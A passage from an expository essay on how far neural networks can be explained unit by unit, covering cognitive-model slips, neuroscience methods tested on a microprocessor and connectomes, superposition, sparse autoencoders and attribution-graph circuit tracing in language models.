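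They also manipulated the hidden state directly, moving it in small steps from its usual tea pattern towards the corresponding coffee pattern. They held the scene fixed at the end of the sugar routine in tea-making, where the correct action is to put down the spoon. As the state moved, the output unit for "put down" became less active and the one for "look at the carton" became more active. Once the second was more active than the first, the network would start to put cream in the tea. When tea had been more common in training, the state had to move further before this happened, which accounts for the effect of training frequency on slips. This explanation refers to single output units, because each stands for an action, but it refers to the hidden units only as a group.

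A complete unit-level account could reproduce the same slip. But its record of the hidden layer during one coffee-making sequence would have 1,850 entries (37 steps × 50 hidden units), and a reader could study them all without noticing that the network had lost information about the sugar several steps before the slip. Botvinick and Plaut had to sort the states by whether the cup contained sugar to discover this, and that is a fact about the task that no list of units and weights includes.

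Single units may still be useful for explaining this network. The noise affected all the hidden units at once, and the distances add up differences across all of them, so neither shows how much each unit contributes. Perhaps five of them hold most of the record of the sugar. Researchers would have to disturb the units individually to find out.

The analysis also allows for schemas of a sort. Botvinick and Plaut say that the notion may be useful for describing behaviour over time, but that "the system itself contains no schemas at all". This is correct if a schema has to be a node. But moving the hidden state from the tea pattern to the coffee pattern changes what the network does next. Information about which drink it is making is therefore one of the causes of its behaviour, even though that information is spread over many units and no one put it there by hand.

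### Goals and flexibility

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, understood their opponents to be claiming that, in routine behaviour, schemas and goals are by-products that cause nothing. They compared the two models and concluded that only explicit goals and schemas that are arranged in a hierarchy and play a causal role can explain how flexibly people act. In their view, the recurrent network depends too much on the sequences it was trained on.

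If a friend has already sweetened the coffee, a person who wants one sugar won't add more. Botvinick and Plaut's network would, because its training sequences included that step and none of its inputs indicate that the coffee is already sweet. Cooper and Shallice's hierarchical model of 2000 has explicit goals, but it would add the sugar too. It marks a subgoal as achieved when the schema for that subgoal finishes, without checking the cup, which Cooper and Shallice acknowledge is a simplification. Representing a goal prevents this mistake only if something compares the goal with the state of the world.

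Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2004 that behaviour can look goal-directed without any special representation of goals. They say their network learned to keep sipping until the cup was empty. But in the coffee and tea sequences they print, the cup is always empty after exactly two sips, so the network may instead have learned to sip twice. Testing it with a cup that held five sips would show which it had learned. They also mention an unpublished observation that networks of this kind can swap equivalent routines and so produce sequences that never occurred in training, which would answer part of the criticism.

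The two sides were closer on goals than the titles of their papers suggest. Botvinick and Plaut accepted that people sometimes use explicit goals, and proposed adding a group of units to represent them. They also expected that planning, noticing errors and handling several tasks at once would require additions to the model. In their reply to the 2006 criticism, they argued that their critics had mistaken details of one implementation for flaws in the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks as a class can do. The second point is fair, but if some recurrent network could learn almost any behaviour, the theory predicts little about a person until someone specifies that person's training.

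Experiments with people give the critics some support. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances quite readily and chose actions based on more than which steps had usually occurred together. A network that has learned only a fixed set of sequences would have difficulty doing this. But the experiments don't establish that people have a separate node for each goal.

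Later models were designed to combine the strengths of both. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* identifies a second major shortcoming of the 2004 network, its inability to account for goal-directed behaviour, and proposes learning from reward as a remedy for this as well as for the training problem. In *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) observe that earlier models lacked either a way to learn or a connection to deliberate control, and present a recurrent network intended to have both. In the goal circuit model, which the same researchers published in 2014, explicit goals guide a network that gradually learns the routine. With practice the network needs less guidance, but the goals can still intervene at any point. An explanation of the model's behaviour would have to name the goals for the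 early attempts and any later departures from habit, but could describe the practised parts by the states of the learned network.

### The distance to an hour

Neither of the two original models specifies how many seconds a step lasts. Botvinick and Plaut's network takes 37 steps to make and drink the coffee, and Cooper and Shallice's model takes 12 actions to prepare a cup. If a person takes two minutes to complete the 37 steps, an hour at the same pace contains 30 × 37 = 1,110 steps.

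Cooper and Shallice distinguish three levels of action and restrict their model to the middle one, which covers tasks such as brushing one's teeth or making breakfast. Below it are single movements such as reaching for a cup, and above it are activities such as a visit to the doctor. The parts of a visit to the doctor vary widely in length, and a person can do unrelated things between them, such as buying something on the way. An hour of behaviour often has this looser structure.

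A longer task also makes it harder to keep a record of what has happened. In the coffee task, the hidden units have to preserve the information about the sugar through the 11 steps of adding cream. Such networks can have difficulty learning to keep information while it doesn't affect the output, so Botvinick and Plaut penalized the network during training for changing its hidden activations too quickly. They later found that it could learn these tasks equally well without the penalty. It is much less clear that 50 activations, all of which can change at every step, could preserve the same information through a ten-minute phone call, when the network would also have to use them to conduct the conversation.

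The network cannot store its state before the call and recover it afterwards. Botvinick and Plaut suggest that a model of less routine behaviour may need a separate memory for particular events. Without one, the woman who comes back to her breakfast after the call would have to look at the kettle and the toast to see what she had done, and taste the coffee to know whether she had put sugar in it.

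## What can be learned by studying the units one at a time?

Botvinick and Plaut explained their network's slips without mentioning individual hidden units, so their explanation doesn't show what each unit contributes. One way to find out is to switch a unit off and see what goes wrong, which engineers call ablation and biologists call lesioning. Another is to record when the unit is active and look for something in the task that varies with it. Neuroscientists have used both methods on brains for decades, but they rarely know the right answer beforehand, so they can't easily check whether the methods find it.

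### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip and a nearly identical sister chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced its 3,510 switching transistors and the wires between them, and written a simulator that computes the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

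Engineering students learn how such a chip works without studying its transistors individually. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The part that adds is made of simpler adders for single binary digits. These are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods would lead to this description.

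To test what single transistors do, they forced one at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still got as far as drawing its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, those of the 186 that stopped only Donkey Kong would be called Donkey Kong transistors.

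The transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game. If damaging a transistor stops an adder from carrying a one out of the eights column, the chip still gets 7 + 8 = 15 right, but its answer to 8 + 8 is 0. A game that needs this carry while it starts up will fail, and the other two will run normally. The result depends on which sums each game does as it starts up. A transistor that matters only later in the game would count as having no effect.

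Next, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on like the firing of a neuron, and compared each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as some neurons in the visual system do. The five they show have no direct part in setting the brightness. The transistors' activity and the brightness probably both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

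The remaining methods look at many transistors together, and they did not do much better:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type, and the sorting doesn't show what the circuits compute |
| Comparing the activity of pairs | Very weak correlations | Strong coordination across larger groups |
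| Averaging activity over each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The flow of data, of which the rhythms are a by-product |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Compressing all 3,510 records into six | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip carries out an instruction |

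The chip's averaged activity also roughly resembled pink noise, with power falling as frequency rose. Many neuroscientists read this pattern as a sign of self-organisation, but a small team designed the chip out of separate components. The result supports Wagenmakers and colleagues, who had argued that pink noise is weak evidence against components.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation while they damaged it, or if they had known that processors contain adders and looked for one. Both approaches require some idea of the higher-level description before studying the transistors.

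### Is a chip a fair test?

A chip is simpler than a brain in most respects that ought to matter, since it has one type of part, no randomness and complete records, and Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. They do concede much of the objection that a brain isn't a computer, so failing on a chip proves little. Neurons are far slower than transistors, work in parallel on a much larger scale, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) also mentions this objection, though it favours the general idea of trying out methods on systems that people already understand.

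Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that a trained neural network is a closer match to the brain. Its units work roughly as neurons do, and because training sets the weights, nobody knows in advance how the network solves its task. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because investigators can't steer their analysis towards an answer they already have. They have to derive a prediction from their explanation and test it on the network.

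The studies she reviews suggest that what a unit responds to is a poor guide to its importance. How strongly a unit prefers one kind of input mattered much less to the network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong preferences sometimes went with worse performance. She still expects a trained network to have some description shorter than the list of all its weights and activations, but grants that this description may not satisfy anyone.

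Ablation has a further problem in systems that adapt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a region in the zebra finch's brain. If researchers silence it suddenly, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy it permanently, the song recovers, which suggests that the sudden silencing mainly disturbed other regions that produce the song. Similarly, when researchers remove some attention heads from a language model, later parts of the model make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with the text. The effect of removing a part can therefore be larger or smaller than what that part normally contributes.

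### Animals with complete wiring diagrams

Biologists have mapped every neuron and synapse of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. Such a map, called a connectome, is the closest biology has to the full list of units and connections. Some neurons have clear individual jobs. For example, a pair of neurons called giant fibres triggers a fly's escape jump. *Connectomes* describes how researchers traced the inputs to these neurons and predicted that a group of eight other cells would influence the escape circuit. When they activated the eight cells with light, the giant fibres became easier to excite.

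A connectome still leaves out a lot that determines activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) models 15 worm neurons involved in the choice between crawling forwards and backwards. The worm's connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not whether those synapses together excite or inhibit. Morrison and Young therefore estimated the sign and strength of each connection from 22 recordings of worms' brains. They played back the recorded activity of the 112 other neurons that feed into the group instead of simulating them. They also adjusted the model's speed until its neurons switched between the two states about as often as real ones.

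The model reproduced the irregular switching between forward and backward movement, including which neurons become active together. This is an achievement, but only part of it came from the wiring. The model also needed recorded input from the other 112 neurons, so explaining the same 15 neurons for an hour would require an hour of those recordings.

Another recent model, BAAIWorm, combines a simulated nervous system with a simulated body and crawls towards an attractive target. Morrison and Young note that its builders fitted many of its parameters by machine learning and concentrated on coordinated forward movement. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) likewise describes an integrated model of worm, body and surroundings as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than of the whole nervous system.

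Other researchers have activated worm neurons with light and recorded the rest of the brain to measure how signals spread. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, the groups of neurons found in these measurements differ meaningfully from the groups in a simulation based on wiring. The comparison is rough because the two sets of neurons don't match exactly. But the measurements include the effects of chemicals that neurons release outside their synapses, which the simulation omits.

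### Twenty seconds in the life of a simulated fly

Researchers have gone further with the fly, using wiring alone. An earlier brain model with about 127,400 highly simplified neurons predicted which cells drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applies that model's settings, unchanged, to a map of 172,433 cells in one fly's brain and nerve cord, without fitting anything to the fly's behaviour.

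Each neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = −52 − *v* + *g*

Here *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When *v* passes −45, the neuron fires and *v* returns to −52. Each of its outgoing synapses then adds 0.275 to the receiving neuron's *g*, or subtracts 0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory. For a single firing to make a resting neuron fire, it must arrive through about 160 synapses. Without input, a neuron loses about 63% of any disturbance to its voltage every 20 milliseconds. As in the network of dog, cat and milk, anything that lasts must therefore come from something other than the single unit.

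Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using criteria for success they had written down beforehand. Seven passed. For example, activating the neurons that taste sugar made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. The response to sugar disappeared when the researchers shuffled the connections between neurons. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input.

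The other results show what the wiring diagram lacks. In the simulation, the giant fibre failed to drive the muscle neuron for the jump because the diagram doesn't record the direct electrical contacts that the two also have in real flies. Adding such a contact by hand restored the response. Neurons that steer a walking fly turned the simulated fly the wrong way when the network was otherwise silent. In real flies, these neurons probably work by reducing activity on one side, and the silent network had no activity to reduce.

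The researchers then connected the network to a simulated fly body and gave the fly up to 20 seconds to find sources of an odour in arenas with walls. The fly reached 95% of the sources, but only 18% when the network's connections were shuffled. When the researchers replayed the leg commands from a run without sensory input, starting the fly from a slightly rotated position, it reached only 2%. This agrees with the earlier point that surroundings control much of behaviour from moment to moment.

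However, a hand-written rule, not the network, decides which way the fly turns by comparing the smell on its left and right. The network mainly supplies the rule with one number, the valence, which is the activity of cells that promote approach minus the activity of cells that promote avoidance. All these cells are in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. With its 4,608 mushroom-body neurons disabled, the fly found none of three odour sources in any of 20 runs. When the researchers then fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its normal average of 1.41, the fly found all three in every run. For this behaviour, a single constant could replace 4,608 neurons. This is partly because the rule takes nothing else from them, but it shows that explaining a particular result may require little of a unit-level account.

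Twenty seconds is 1/180 of an hour. The simulated fly can also learn, which could in principle carry information for longer. After six short training episodes that paired an odour with a punishment signal, weakened synapses in the mushroom body made the fly turn away from that odour. But the punishment signal alone had almost the same effect. In a real fly, 5% to 10% of the main cells in the mushroom body respond to a given odour, whereas in the model 68% do. A loop of neurons that excite one another keeps most of them firing after the odour has gone, which doesn't happen in a real fly. When the researchers reduced one class of synapse in this loop to 15% of its strength, punishment changed the fly's behaviour only if the odour was present.

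Models of this kind also mostly omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Hunger and sleepiness depend partly on them, so leaving them out matters more over longer periods. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, and say that no method yet records every firing of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Developers of language models have neither difficulty, but their problem is that few units have jobs as clear as the giant fibre's.

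### Three features in two units

Some units in artificial networks have a recognisable meaning. About ten years ago, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). More often, a unit in a language model responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call such units polysemantic (having many meanings) and attribute them to superposition.

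The distributed patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap because the animals are alike. Superposition can make unrelated features share units, simply because the network has more features to store than units to store them in. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has two units and needs to record whether a text is in French, whether it is inside quotation marks, and whether it is about chess. Each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the two units:

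- French: (1, 0)
- quotation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

These pairs are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, later parts of the network multiply each unit's activation by the corresponding number in the feature's pair, add the two results and replace a negative total with 0.

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French reading | Quotation reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
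| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French quotation | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| French quotation about chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, it comes through perfectly. When two are active, each appears at half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. This interference results from storing three features in two units.

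Sharing units causes few errors if the features are rare. If each of the three features is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7% of texts. A network that reserved one unit for French and one for quotations would have no unit left for chess, so it would be wrong about chess in 5% of texts. But if each feature were present in half of all texts, two or more would occur together half the time, and sharing units would not be worthwhile. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, but it would be a simple explanation of why their units are so hard to interpret.

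Ablation gives confusing results even in this tiny network. If unit 2 stays at 0, the network still recognises French perfectly, but quotations and chess now produce the same readings, 0.25 for each. Unit 2 therefore helps to tell quotations and chess apart, but isn't a unit for either one. An investigator would be unlikely to guess that from a list of texts that activate it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

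If features are directions and few are present at once, it should be possible to recover them from a record of the units' activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the activations *x* of one layer for one token, turns them into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, and uses that list to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

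*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of constants. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, and its length stays fixed at 1. Training adjusts all of these over many examples to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum over all features *i* of *fᵢ*)

The left term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The right term penalises active features, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of features, none of which would have to mean anything. The columns of *W*₂ have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the feature strengths tiny and the columns very long.

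Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to describe what those texts have in common. The idea used to extract features goes back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of weights.

An autoencoder usually lengthens the list of possible parts but shortens the list of active ones. Suppose a layer has 4,000 units and the autoencoder has 64,000 features, of which 50 are active for a typical token. The list of possible parts is 16 times as long, but the list of active features is one-eightieth as long as the list of activations, and many of those features have names. This is called activation sparsity, and it is most useful for explaining a single moment.

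### Different lists for the same network

The penalty also makes features come out weaker than they are. If a single feature is present with strength *s*, the autoencoder's loss, (*s* − *f*)² + *λf*, is lowest when *f* is *s* − *λ*/2, or 0 if that is negative. With *λ* = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one of strength 0.08 disappears. Some later designs use a different penalty to reduce this shrinkage. In practice, *x* and *x̂* still differ, and the language model uses whatever that difference contains, but no feature on the list describes it.

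The list also depends on the investigator's choices. In the example with two units, a French quotation produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). Describing them as French plus quotation takes two features of strength 1, with a penalty of 2*λ*. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature, "French quotation", pointing in exactly that direction, one feature of strength 1 is enough and the penalty is only *λ*. The training objective therefore favours the combined feature, provided that French quotations are common enough in the training texts to justify using a feature for them. With other texts, or a smaller autoencoder, French and quotation might remain separate. Both lists describe the same activity, so neither is the single true one.

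The set of features an autoencoder learns can mislead an investigator who wants to intervene. If it has learned a combined feature for French quotations, its French feature may be inactive on those texts. Switching off the French feature would then have no effect on them, and the investigator might conclude that the model doesn't use the language of a quotation. Barez and colleagues list related failures, including features that split into several narrower ones, features that become active in place of a more general feature in some cases, duplicates, and dead features that are never active.

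A second autoencoder trained on the same model can produce different features. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that a sparse decomposition isn't unique, and work from 2026 in which individual features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A subspace is the set of all activity patterns that a group of directions can produce. Two autoencoders may divide up the same subspace differently, as two people might describe positions in a flat field using different pairs of compass directions. A claim about the whole group of features is therefore more reliable than a claim about one feature in it.

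Autoencoders remain a standard tool in 2026, but specialists disagree about how much to expect from them. Sawant and Krejčí present them as a way to separate tangled activity into distinct features that people can interpret, although their review did not assess the quality of the studies it covers. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, and say it is unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internals are good enough to deal with its most serious failures. They also cover replacing whole layers with sparse substitutes to trace how features affect each other, and training networks with few connections from the start.

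Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a feature or a larger pattern, as a hypothesis to test. For the supposed French feature, researchers would predict which later activations should change when they strengthen it and which should not, then check whether a quotation in French behaves like other French text.

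## How large does the explanation of a single output become?

An investigator with a good list of features still has to find out which of them affected each other and the output. A network with *n* units has up to *n*² directed connections, including those from units to themselves, and 2ⁿ subsets of units that might matter together. Subsets matter because either of two units may be enough to produce an output. Switching off one of them then changes nothing, and someone who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither is involved. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time. Disabling every pair would have taken 6,158,295 tests per game.

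The 50 hidden units in Botvinick and Plaut's coffee network have 2,500 connections among themselves and can form about 1.1 quadrillion subsets. Testing every subset at a million per second would take 36 years. For the 68 units of the Jets and Sharks network, it would take over nine million years.

These are upper limits. Most connections may be too weak to matter for a particular output, so an explanation of that output could be much shorter. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published measurements of how much shorter such explanations are.

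### Tracing one token

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain single tokens with attribution graphs, diagrams of the features active on one text and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. They studied a small 18-layer research model and a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the small model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

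They begin by replacing the feed-forward layers, whose units are hard to interpret because of superposition. The replacement is a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, but a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can do the layer's job. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one:

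*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*enc(*l*) × *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = sum over all layers *k* up to *l* of *W*dec(*k*→*l*) × *a*(*k*)

Here *x*(*l*) is the residual stream at layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is the list of feature strengths there, and *ŷ*(*l*) is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. *W*enc and *W*dec are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets a feature to 0 unless its input passes a threshold. Training reduces the prediction errors and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for the small model has 10 million features, and an average of 88 are active per token. The largest for Haiku has 30 million, and an average of 235 are active.

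A transcoder is an imperfect substitute. With the largest one in place, the small model's most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases. This was a fairly hard test, because the researchers had left out texts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

To explain one particular text, the researchers therefore add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no explanation of their own. The researchers also freeze attention by recording how much each attention head took from each earlier token in the original model and treating those amounts as fixed. They do the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream. For this text, the altered model now gives exactly the same output as the original.

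Freezing these parts makes the effects between features linear. The effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is

effect of *s* on *t* = *aₛ* × *w*(*s*→*t*)

This is the same product of activation and weight as in any connectionist network, except that *w* is the sum over all the routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its total input, so it's clear how much each source feature contributed. If three features contribute 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2, the total is 1.1.

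### Cutting the graph down

A graph of all these effects can have millions of edges even for a short text, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the effects and divide them so that the effects on each node add up to 1. In the example above, the three features get shares of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. If *A* is the table of all these shares, *A*² contains the influence of every node on every other by paths of two steps, *A*³ by paths of three, and so on. The total is

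*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the feature that received the three inputs has a share of 0.5 in the output token, then the input with a share of 0.60 has an influence of 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 by that path. The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then prunes the edges between them.

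The number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, while the share of behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Some graphs are small, as these results for another acronym show. The completeness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

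| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 27 costs a third of the completeness score. Which row is best depends on the reader.

Finally, researchers group the remaining features by hand. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one. The finished diagram fits on half a page. The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and these promote the output "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial also weakened, as expected from the diagram.

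### When the graphs work

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path that skips Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The short explanation "it works out the state, then the capital" therefore correctly predicts the effect of this intervention.

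The explanation of one token sometimes includes features that were active several tokens earlier. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

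The researchers say that they selected these successes. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried. When the method works, a trained person can usually see the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing it takes longer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for texts of only tens of words.

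### When they don't

Some failures come from the frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, labelled A to C. The model chose B, 1945. The graph shows that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph includes the information about the right answer that an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.

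Others come from the error nodes. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

The graphs also include only active features, but an output sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and the name of a well-known person suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to notice these features among tens of millions of other inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues identified the relevant features by comparing the question with one about an invented name.

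Even a readable graph may describe the wrong mechanism, because it describes the altered model, not the original. The researchers made the same small changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. This mismatch is less worrying for the Dallas example, where they changed the original model and saw its answer change as predicted.

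*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a later tool that aims to reduce the computation needed to find circuits. It infers the connections between parts of a model statistically instead of intervening on them. For *L* places in the model, the computation grows with the number of pairs, *L*(*L* − 1)/2, which is 190 for 20 places and 780 for 40. Whether CircuitLasso needs less computation than the leading intervention method therefore depends on how many places a researcher includes. Even with a faster search, someone still has to spend hours reading the graph.

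### From one token to an hour

Suppose, as an illustration, that the agent repairing a program writes 50 tokens a second for an hour, ignoring the time a real agent spends waiting for tests to run. It would write 180,000 tokens. With 100 active features per token, an account of the hour would start with 18 million feature activations, before any edges were drawn between them. Reading one activation per second would take 5,000 hours. With the measured averages of 88 and 235 active features per token, the total would be about 16 million for the small model and 42 million for Haiku.

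Explaining every token separately would take far longer. At two hours per graph, it would take 360,000 hours, or 180 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. If the success rate stayed at one in four, 45,000 of the tokens would have satisfying explanations.

Nobody would explain every token, because most are uninteresting. For example, it seldom matters why the agent closed a bracket. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the same feature is often active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar connections each time, so many of the explanations would repeat each other. If only one token in a thousand needs explaining, that leaves 180 graphs, or nine weeks of work.

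But the investigator then has to know which 180 tokens to choose. She would probably look for the points where the agent opened the wrong file, saw the tests fail and dropped its first idea, and she needs a higher-level description of the hour to find them. Each graph would also be harder to read than the published ones, because a token near the end of the hour can depend on any of the more than 100,000 before it. Anthropic says the method needs improvement before it can handle texts of thousands of words.

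### Why a gas is easier

Large numbers alone don't make a short description impossible. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, more than a quadrillion times as many as the 18 million activations in the agent's hour. Yet its pressure *p* follows from three numbers and a constant:

*p* = *NkT* / *V*

*N* is the number of molecules, *T* the temperature, *V* the volume, and *k* a constant that is the same for every gas. Using the formula doesn't require knowing where any molecule is.

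This works because the molecules are interchangeable. If two of them swapped places and speeds, the pressure would stay the same. Pressure is the combined effect of many small impacts, and their irregularities average out. The typical relative fluctuation in such a sum is about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of molecules, so the law becomes more accurate as *N* grows.

In most networks, unlike in a gas, it matters which unit holds which number, so an average over the units would lose the information. In the example with two units and three features, a French text produces the activations 1 and 0. If the two units swap activations, the network no longer detects French and instead detects a quotation, with a strength of 0.87. A description gets long when many parts do different jobs, and this can happen in a network with far fewer parts than a gas.

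Grouping features is a way to find parts that are interchangeable for a given purpose. The three features for "Digital" can replace each other in an explanation of the acronym, but not of how the model handles capital letters. In the extreme case of the simulated fly's search for odours, one constant could replace 4,608 neurons.

A short law also predicts only some things. The gas law predicts the pressure on the container's wall but not where a particular molecule will be in an hour. Similarly, a short description of the agent's hour might explain why it changed course without predicting its variable names.

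### Is a working network a theory?

Psychologists debated a related problem decades before attribution graphs existed. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), McCloskey argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory of cognition nor a simulation of one, although it may help researchers develop a theory.

Suppose a network learns to read words aloud and makes the same mistakes as people. Many of its properties might explain this, including its number of units, learning rule, training examples and way of encoding letters. Its success doesn't show which of these matter or which people share. Someone has to analyse the network to find out, and the result of that analysis could become a theory. "Drink until the cup is empty" and "sip twice" are different theories of what Botvinick and Plaut's network learned, and the network's correct performance doesn't show which is right.

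Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, went further and asked what the models are if they aren't theories in the traditional scientific sense, and why anyone should pay attention to them. Goldsmith (1998) answered with a distinction that Mark Seidenberg drew in 1993. A descriptive theory systematically summarises experimental data, while an explanatory theory derives the data from more general principles. Goldsmith thought Green was looking for a descriptive theory. On this view, a network can contribute to an explanation by showing that, for example, gradual learning over distributed patterns is enough to produce a certain kind of error.

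This reply has some merit, but it explains behaviour through the principles behind the trained network rather than through the network itself. Those principles may explain why networks of a certain type tend to make slips, but they don't explain why this agent opened this file.

McCloskey's argument also applies to circuit tracing. A transcoder with 30 million features is another network that imitates Haiku, and imitation alone would not make it a theory of Haiku. Explanation begins when people name the features, discard most of them and test what remains. The half-page diagram of the acronym is a small theory extracted from a full graph that is closer to data.

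### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

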